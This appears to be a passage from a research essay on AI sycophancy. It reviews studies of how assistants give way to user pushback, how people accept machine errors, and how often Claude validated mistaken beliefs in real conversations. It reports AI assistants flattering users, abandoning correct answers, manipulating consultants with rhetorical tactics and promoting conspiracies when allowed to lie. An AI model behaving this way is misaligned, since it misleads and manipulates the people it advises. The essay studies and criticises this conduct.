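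Cheng also chose imagined disputes in which GPT-4o had disagreed with the forum's verdict, so the sycophantic advice was wrong by the experiment's standard. This is a sensible way to study the effects of bad affirmation, but it can't show what happens over a typical mix of questions, where the user is often right and the assistant often knows something useful.

Conlon and Schwardmann write that Cheng's experiments do not show how AI advice affects people compared with deciding without it, and they note that Rathje found no effect from standard models. They also accept that sycophancy may be more harmful on subjects closer to people's identities, and cite both teams' results as suggestive evidence. Cheng's paper came out before this version of their criticism and doesn't address it, but her comparison is still the relevant one for a lab deciding how its assistant should behave.

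The studies may also disagree about what users want because they used different comparison groups. Cheng's participants preferred the model that endorsed their behaviour to the one that disapproved of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People may like an assistant that sides with them without liking it more when it flatters them further. Hall and Hart's experiment fits this, since people enjoyed its default model about as much as the validating one.

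### Sycophantic, candid or no advice

None of these experiments included a candid assistant. A chatbot instructed to challenge everyone is as indiscriminate as one instructed to agree with everyone. The disapproving model in Cheng's live chat may have criticised people who had done nothing wrong, and Rathje's disagreeable chatbots questioned participants' beliefs whatever they were.

Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots give a rough idea of what a more balanced one might do. As the share of supportive arguments rose from 62% to 77%, convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.03 standard deviations, or by about 0.012 for each percentage point. If the same relationship held in the other direction, an assistant that gave equal numbers of arguments for each side would produce this much convergence:

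0.22 + (62 − 50) × 0.012 ≈ 0.36

By this estimate, the ordinary chatbot did better than no chatbot but achieved only about 60% of what a balanced one would have. The exact figure is unreliable because nobody tested an assistant that balanced. If users learn to correct for slant, the balanced chatbot's advantage would also shrink as they got used to the ordinary one. And a candid assistant wouldn't always be balanced, because some questions have a correct answer that it should give. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that a sycophantic assistant can improve people's decisions, but by less than a franker one would.

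Without a chatbot, someone might ask a friend rather than go without advice. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' behaviour 49% more often than people did. Those people were answering questions from strangers, and friends may be kinder. But if an assistant replaces someone who would have disagreed with the user, comparing it with no chat will underestimate the harm.

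Some evidence suggests that assistants start to compete with friends as a source of personal advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

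## What happens when the assistant holds firm instead?

A capitulation deprives a mistaken user of a correction only if a firm reply would have persuaded them, so the capitulation effect for these users depends on how often people accept correction from an AI. Persuasion researchers have measured how often an AI talks people out of false beliefs. Few of them had capitulation in mind, but their results give a rough idea of how much a firm reply would help.

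### Conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that people do change their minds is a 2024 paper in Science, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received those reasons and argued against the theory for three rounds, and participants could reply in each one. The conversation took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the same model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

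Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. So the conversation left about 25 in 100 believers no longer inclined to accept the theory.

The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. If ordinary corrections last as well as these did, an assistant that capitulates may deprive the user of a correction that would have lasted for months.

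The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview, and larger among those who trusted AI. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

In 2026 Science attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described them, and a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the team posted corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The researchers say the new results match the old ones in direction, significance and rough size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help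 debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the findings in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The exact figures may change a little, but the effect is very unlikely to disappear.

Other experiments have also found that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction in those beliefs, and Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes new work showing that chatbots can counter theories that are still emerging. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 people, and most still reduced belief.

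The most useful follow-up on pushback is Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, because it included a group that was only told the claim was incorrect. The participants were 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. A conversation that answered each person's own claims reduced their confidence more than either the simple denial or an unrelated chat did. An assistant that only repeats "no, it's 356" will therefore probably persuade fewer people than one that shows the arithmetic or asks where the 400 came from.

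### First answers are sticky

People who believe conspiracy theories have often spent years collecting evidence, so their beliefs are an odd model for everyday mistakes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, the fact-checking study described earlier, is closer to the oven question. Each of its 304 participants judged 12 factual claims, read one AI message about each, and judged the claim again. The AI was always right, so when agreement with it rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, the share of wrong judgments fell from 36.7% to 20.0%, a net reduction of about 45%.

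The share of wrong answers that people corrected must be somewhat higher, because a few people also abandoned right answers, sometimes after misreading which side the AI was on. But the researchers excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual claims, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

Detailed messages in a neutral, moderately confident voice changed minds most. Messages with phrases like "undoubtedly" shifted people's ratings but produced fewer outright reversals. An assistant that holds firm will probably do better if it doesn't sound more certain than it did the first time.

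People are less likely to change their minds when the AI only gives them its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and members of the public trying to spot deepfakes. When the AI correctly disagreed with someone's first judgment, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They told good advice from bad somewhat better than chance, but mostly they kept their first judgment.

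Case difficulty can't fully explain this. Berger and colleagues also looked at what a second person decided about the same disputed cases without seeing the AI's advice. That person reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time, about twice as often as the first person switched to it. Explanations didn't reliably fix the problem. Dermatologists in one dataset were no more accurate when the AI explained its diagnosis than when it gave the diagnosis alone.

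People can be even harder to persuade on social and political questions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) followed people over repeated conversations and found that many stayed close to their first opinions. Those who changed their minds tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. On these questions, though, keeping one's opinion isn't necessarily a mistake.

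A correct AI persuades about 34% of mistaken people when it gives only a verdict, at least 45% when it gives a short message with sources, and about 25% when it argues at length about a theory they cherish.

None of these figures quite measures how often a firm reply persuades a user who has pushed back. That user has already read the correct answer and rejected it, so the people who were easiest to persuade are no longer in the group. If the first answer convinces 45 of 100 mistaken users, only the other 55 are left for the firm reply to persuade. Nobody knows how many of them it would convince, though it's presumably a smaller share than the first answer did.

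The conspiracy experiments come closest to this situation, because participants had laid out their case beforehand and could object in every round. The 25-point effect in those experiments is not far from the 30 points in the earlier invented example of mistaken users who object. But the experiments compared a firm argument with a chat about something else, whereas a capitulating assistant has already stated the truth once before withdrawing it. The effect of holding firm rather than capitulating is therefore probably below 25 points for beliefs this entrenched. Weakly held beliefs, such as a half-remembered oven temperature, should be easier to change.

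### Why people argue less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers an explanation for why an AI can change minds. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, participants talked to an AI instructed to change their opinion. Some believed they were talking to a person, and others knew it was an AI.

People who thought they were talking to a person argued back. They disagreed openly more often, used "but" and "however" more, and gave more reasons for their own view. People who knew they were talking to an AI mostly listened, and the AI persuaded them more. Arguing makes people harder to persuade because coming up with reasons for what they already think strengthens their opinion.

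Tomaino and Jung think people hold back because they see an AI's position as fixed. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, but there is little point in trying if the other side can't be persuaded. Three further tests support this explanation.

- When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank.
- The same thing happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner.
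- When the AI sent a one-way message that nobody could answer, its advantage over a human disappeared.

A visible concession should work like the first of these, because it shows the user more convincingly than a researcher's instruction could that this assistant can be talked round. If the theory is right, the user will argue more the next time they disagree, rehearse their own reasons, and become harder to correct. A capitulation on a trivial question could then make a later firm reply on a serious one less persuasive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm reply persuades 30% of mistaken users who think the assistant can't be moved and 20% of those who have seen it give way. For every hundred mistaken users who had seen a concession, ten fewer would be corrected in a later dispute. An experiment that stopped after one question would not detect this loss.

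Nobody has tested this inference. Tomaino and Jung's participants heard that the AI could be persuaded but, as far as the account of the experiments shows, didn't see it drop a correct answer. Regular chatbot users may also know that assistants give way, in which case they would learn nothing from another concession. Users who push back are already arguing, so they may no longer have the passivity that made the AI persuasive.

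Other researchers explain the AI's influence differently. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found people more open to opposing policy views when they thought the message came from an AI. Tormala's team had expected this, reasoning that people assume an AI has no agenda. If so, a concession would reduce the assistant's influence only if it made the assistant look eager to please.

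The label "AI" may not help an assistant persuade people at all. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that belief fell whether or not participants recognised the source as an AI, and *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes that chatbots persuade people despite being seen as AI. These results don't rule out Tomaino and Jung's theory, since people defending a conspiracy theory may argue with anybody, but they suggest that what the assistant says matters more than whether the user thinks it can be persuaded.

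### When the firm assistant is wrong

Everything so far assumes the assistant is right. In the Science experiments, about 1% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control research programme. GPT-4 Turbo was told to argue against these too, but the participants' belief in them didn't fall. That is mildly reassuring, but the group was so small that the estimate is almost useless by itself.

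Larger experiments are less reassuring. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models whose instructions allowed them to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than did those who heard the case against it.

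Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction works on a model that is lying, but it may not help much when a model defends an honest mistake, because the model already treats its claims as accurate.

Current models are also highly persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than humans ranging from laypeople to experts. A user who is right may therefore still lose an argument with an assistant that holds firm.

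Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the tactics in GPT-4's replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 defended it, even when it was wrong. It first cited a lot of statistics that supported the recommendation. When they pressed harder, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but didn't change the recommendation. If they still weren't satisfied, it added further appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

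*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, so the 72 were presumably the ones who tried to check GPT-4's output.

The researchers argue that having a person check the AI's work is a weaker safeguard than companies assume. They may be right, but counting the AI's tactics doesn't show how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation because of them. Some of the tactics would be good behaviour in a model that was right. A user who asks for a justification should get figures and working, and in a transcript a sound defence can look a lot like a stubborn one.

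GPT-4 held firm with the consultants, although models of its generation readily abandoned correct answers in the flip-rate tests. The type of challenge probably explains much of the difference. Many of the consultants were asking for clarification or justification, which prompts a model to defend its answer. They were also discussing an open-ended business case, where GPT-4 often had no short rival answer to switch to. The same model could easily give in to a user who insists on a wrong number and also defend a wrong analysis to a user who only asks how it was reached.

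### How often must the assistant be right?

Holding firm helps mistaken users and hurts correct ones, so its value depends on how often the assistant is right when the two disagree. Take a question with two possible answers, so that in any dispute exactly one side is right. Berger and colleagues' averages can stand in for how users respond: they accept a correct firm reply 34% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. Suppose also that users keep their own answer whenever the assistant concedes. Then, per 100 disputes:

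extra users who end up right if the assistant holds firm = 0.34 × disputes where it is right − 0.20 × disputes where it is wrong

The table shows how many of 100 users end up with the right answer under three policies.

| Assistant is right in | Always concedes | Always holds firm | Holds firm only when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 disputes | 10 | 39 | 41 |
| 62 of 100 disputes | 38 | 51 | 59 |
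| 37 of 100 disputes | 63 | 63 | 76 |
| 20 of 100 disputes | 80 | 71 | 87 |

Holding firm is better than giving in as long as the assistant is right in more than 37% of disputes. The break-even point is below 50% because people resist wrong advice more than right advice. If a firm reply were equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, as the experiments on promoting conspiracies suggest it can be, the break-even point would be 50%.

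The benefit of holding firm depends on the assistant's accuracy in disputes, which is usually lower than its overall accuracy. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right 77% of the time overall but only 62% of the time when it disagreed with the person (about 21 of the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases). Huang's WildChat figures imply that about two-thirds of pushback was against correct positions, which suggests a similar rate for chatbots. At that level of accuracy, always holding firm leaves 13 more users in 100 with the right answer than always conceding does.

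When the assistant argues more persuasively, holding firm helps more if it is usually right and does more harm if it is usually wrong. With the persuasion rates from Jones and colleagues' first conversations, 84% for true answers and 57% for false ones, the break-even point barely changes, at 40%. But an assistant that is right in 90% of disputes now gains 70 users per hundred by holding firm, and one that is right in 20% loses 29.

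The last column of the table describes an assistant that always knows when it is wrong, and no such assistant exists. Training against capitulation may also suppress some self-correction, as Claude Opus 5's reluctance to accept correct suggestions showed. Based on the 37% figure, users benefit on balance if the assistant is right in more than roughly 37 of every 100 disputes where training makes it hold firm instead of conceding.

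The first reductions in the flip rate should pass that test easily, because an assistant that abandons plain facts when asked "are you sure?" is mostly abandoning correct answers. Later reductions may not pass it, because models give way most on hard questions where their answers are unsettled. The last few percentage points therefore probably come from disputes in which the assistant is often wrong, and a laboratory that cut the rate to zero could leave its users worse off than one that stopped earlier.

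The calculation ignores changes in confidence. It also treats every wrong belief as equally harmful, although talking a nurse out of the correct dose is much worse than failing to correct an error in a recipe.

An assistant can do better than any fixed level of firmness by rechecking its answer when someone objects, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did with arithmetic. Rechecking helps little when the assistant is nearly always right. In the table, perfect discernment adds only two users per hundred over pure stubbornness at 90% accuracy, but 13 at 37% accuracy. Rechecking should also work better when users explain why they disagree, because a cook who says "my recipe card has 400 written on it" gives the assistant something to check.

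## How readily do people accept a machine's errors?

When a user asks "are you sure?" about a correct answer, only as a test, and the assistant gives in, the exchange ends with a wrong answer from a machine. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people handle wrong output from machines, first with pilots and later with doctors. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In their experiments the machine errs without any prompting from the user, so the results apply much better to some capitulations than to others.

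### False alarms and missing alarms

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research, as Sánchez notes in *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Cockpit computers had begun to take over tasks such as navigating and diagnosing faults. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for two kinds of error pilots make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves.

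An error of commission means acting on a machine's wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down an engine because the computer reports a fire, although every gauge looks normal. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the computer doesn't flag a falling fuel level and the pilot never checks the fuel gauge.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the plane and recommended decisions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the group without it did better. According to the NASA report *Automation*, an aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly, but it also caused omissions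 that people without one didn't make.

Radiologists make errors of omission too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign there was nothing to find.

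### Doctors shown wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

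In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 doctors training in radiology 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For each case, they randomly assigned each doctor an estimate that either matched expert opinion or differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. The doctors then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

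| Study | Participants | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
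| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

Surprisingly, wrong advice misled very experienced radiologists far more than it misled advanced residents. Differences in the tasks probably explain this better than differences between the groups. The residents read a written description of the findings, so they could see that it didn't fit the risk estimate. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, and the right category is less obvious from an image.

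Sánchez points out that the AI in the mammogram study was fake and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient was at risk. Neither study had doctors judge the same cases without AI advice, so the differences in the table combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from Pakistan. In summer 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

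Physicians who got error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Those who got flawed advice in three of their six cases scored 73.3%, and their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases. If they did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they got only about 62% of the other three right, nearly 30 points below the first group.

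Measuring the harm from wrong advice also requires knowing how often doctors make the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this with 13 Spanish family doctors who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not.

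Most of the agreement with the machine's errors would have happened anyway, because the assistant's wrong diagnoses were ones the doctors found plausible on their own. The remaining 17 percentage points were not statistically significant (p = .09), and the study was small. Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among up to three in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it.

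Doctors also accept machine errors outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they didn't need.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

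Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reported three experiments that tested members of the public with chatbots. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The experiments used seven puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In a classic example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

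In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77.0% compared with 65.3% without the AI, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

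The 79.8% is easy to misread, because many of those people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The AI's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but participants consulted it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If the AI made no difference when nobody opened the chat, all of the loss came from those consultations:

correct answers lost per 100 consultations = 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27

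So people accepted the AI's error in about 80 of every 100 consultations, but only about 27 of their errors were new, because they would probably have made the other 53 without it. The assumption behind this estimate seems reasonable, since in the second experiment people who rarely used the AI did about as well as they did on a puzzle without it.

That second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but followed wrong answers no more often than people with unlimited time (72.3% versus 74.6%). Time pressure therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people accept a chatbot's errors.

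### What helps people catch the errors

The mammogram and resident studies both found that expertise helps, although neither could assign it at random. Among Shaw and Nave's participants, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often, and those who trusted AI more followed them more often. But experts can also be too quick to reject a machine that is right. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases, while doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without access scored 74%.

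Warnings and training have a mixed record. In another flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. In the Pakistani trial, a 20-hour course wasn't enough to protect the physicians. All of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

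Telling people that they are accountable may not help much either. Mosier and colleagues told pilots they would be held accountable, and it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that hadn't been there, which suggests that users' later reports of whether they checked an answer are unreliable.

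Money and feedback had a larger effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people did the puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and were told immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
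| Solved the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who had rewards and feedback became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that people stop following a bad assistant once they see the correct answers. However, the harm from a wrong AI didn't shrink. Compared with having no AI, a wrong AI lowered scores by 12 points without rewards and feedback and by 19 points with them, because people who made an effort also did much better alone. The difference between 12 and 19 could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave introduced rewards and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

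Ease of checking probably matters as well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps doctors more with finding tumours and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at the spot the software has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much work as reaching one. No study in that review tested the idea directly.

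Explanations often don't make a machine's answers easier to check. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations to the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 63.9%. Sánchez argues that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Language models are good at writing persuasive explanations, including for an answer they have just adopted because the user insisted on it.

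Part of the problem arises with human advisers too. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice from each source lowered their accuracy by similar amounts, so removing the AI label would probably not protect users from an error that an assistant adopts under pushback.

### Does this carry over to capitulation?

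In these experiments, the machine introduces the error without prompting from the user. When an assistant capitulates to a mistaken user, the error starts with the user and the assistant withdraws a correct warning. This difference could make the error either easier or harder to accept.

An error made by capitulating could be easier to accept than other machine errors, because people seem to catch mistakes mainly when the machine's output conflicts with what they already think. Advanced residents' median confidence in the AI's risk estimate was 5 out of 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. When an assistant capitulates to a mistaken user, there is no such conflict, because the new answer is the one the user already believed. The capitulation also removes a warning, and the user may then stop looking for the error, much as the screening readers overlooked cancers when the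 AI gave no prompt.

The pilots and radiologists who made errors of omission got no warning. When an assistant capitulates, however, the user has already read the correct answer, perhaps with the reasons for it, and can see the reversal in the chat.

Many mistaken users would also have stayed wrong no matter what the assistant did. The Spanish doctors often made the assistant's mistake without seeing its suggestion, and Shaw and Nave's participants often chose the tempting wrong answer on their own. Mistaken users who push back have also defended their error against a correction, so a firm reply might not have helped.

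Automation bias can also work in the user's favour. Someone who accepts whatever a machine tells them would accept a firm, correct reply too, so they have the most to lose when the assistant gives in. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 92.7% of right answers, but that figure is much too high for users who push back. The participants consulted the AI before submitting an answer, but users who push back have already made a judgment, and Berger and colleagues found that people mostly keep the judgments they have made.

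The experiments apply much better to users who are only testing the assistant. These users have no competing answer of their own, so when the assistant switches, the error comes from the machine, as it does in an error of commission. The lack of a group working without advice also matters less for these users, because the mammogram and resident studies compared wrong advice with right advice, which is close to comparing a capitulation with a firm reply.

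The evidence applies most directly to a professional who questions a correct answer without having another in mind. Suppose an early-stage resident reads a report of a lump that is cancerous and asks an assistant what to do. The assistant correctly recommends a biopsy, but when the resident asks whether it is sure, it recommends another scan in six months instead. On the malignant cases in Dusunceli Atman's study, early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. If this resident responds as they did, the capitulation effect is a drop of 92 − 48 = 44 percentage points in the chance of choosing the right next step.

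That figure comes from only 25 decisions in each condition. The true effect is probably smaller, because this resident has already seen the word "biopsy" and can see that the assistant contradicted itself. But some users may trust a second answer more than the first because it seems to have been rechecked. When professionals ask "are you sure?" to verify an answer and the assistant capitulates, the check itself causes the error, and they may not check again.

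A wrong estimate would probably reduce an advanced resident's accuracy little or not at all. On the same cases, advanced residents chose correctly 88% of the time when the estimate was right and 96% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Professionals are therefore most exposed when they know enough to question an answer but can't judge the reply.

The difficulty of checking an answer should matter for every kind of user. The cook with the oven can convert 180 °C with a calculator in a few seconds. But models concede far more on problems with many steps, which are also the hardest for users to check.

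## What do records of real use show?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the task, the assistant's behaviour and when participants had to decide. Records of real use show what people ask in their own lives, how they object and, occasionally, what they do next. They are much weaker evidence of cause and effect, because nobody assigned the assistant's replies at random.

### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

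Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, led by Anthropic, looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values.

To protect users' privacy, language models reviewed the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. In conversations rated moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

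In the sample, 0.076% of conversations had a severe risk to the user's beliefs. About 720 conversations (0.048%) had signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 270 (0.018%) had signs that the user had acted against their own values. The 0.048% includes conversations with only a moderate risk, so it doesn't mean that most users at severe risk were misled. At a rate of 0.048%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

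Some of these users told Claude it had opened their eyes. They cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most showed no regret. Others sent partners or relatives a message Claude had drafted, then later told Claude that it hadn't sounded like them and that they regretted sending it.

Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. But the 0.048% rate is so low that wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce all of it. The team checked Opus 4.5's ratings against human ratings, and over 95% were within one step of the human's. That is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because mistaking moderate for severe counts as agreement.

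Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by validating them, and it rarely invented claims outright. Users typically brought the belief, asked for confirmation and built on the answer, so they resemble the mistaken user more than the testing user. However, the ratings don't record whether Claude disagreed at first, so they don't distinguish capitulation from initial agreement.

### How often does Claude give way to real pushback?

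Anthropic's study of personal guidance comes closer, because it counted users' objections. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, removed repeat users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these conversations for sycophancy and found it in 9% overall, in 25% of those about relationships, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

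Pushback varied with the topic too. Relationships drew the most, at the 21% mentioned earlier, while parenting drew only 7.9%, as ThePrint reports.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The 18% is the closest available figure to a capitulation rate in everyday use, but it doesn't measure capitulation itself. The grader judged the whole conversation, so the sycophancy may have come before the user objected. The grader also couldn't check whether Claude's first answer was right, which is often impossible to know from hearing one side of a quarrel.

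Part of the gap between 18% and 9% comes from the definition. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that test if nobody challenges it. Another bias narrows the gap, because users whom Claude flatters from the beginning have little reason to object, and their conversations raise the rate in the group without pushback.

Giving way isn't always a mistake, because a new detail can be a good reason to change the advice. ThePrint reports that 38% of users added new details partway through. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after pushback. The newer Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

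These figures allow a rough estimate of how common the problem is. About 6% of conversations were requests for guidance, and people pushed back in about 15% of those. If pushback caused the entire 9-point difference in sycophancy, then the share of all conversations in which it made Claude sycophantic was:

0.06 × 0.15 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,200

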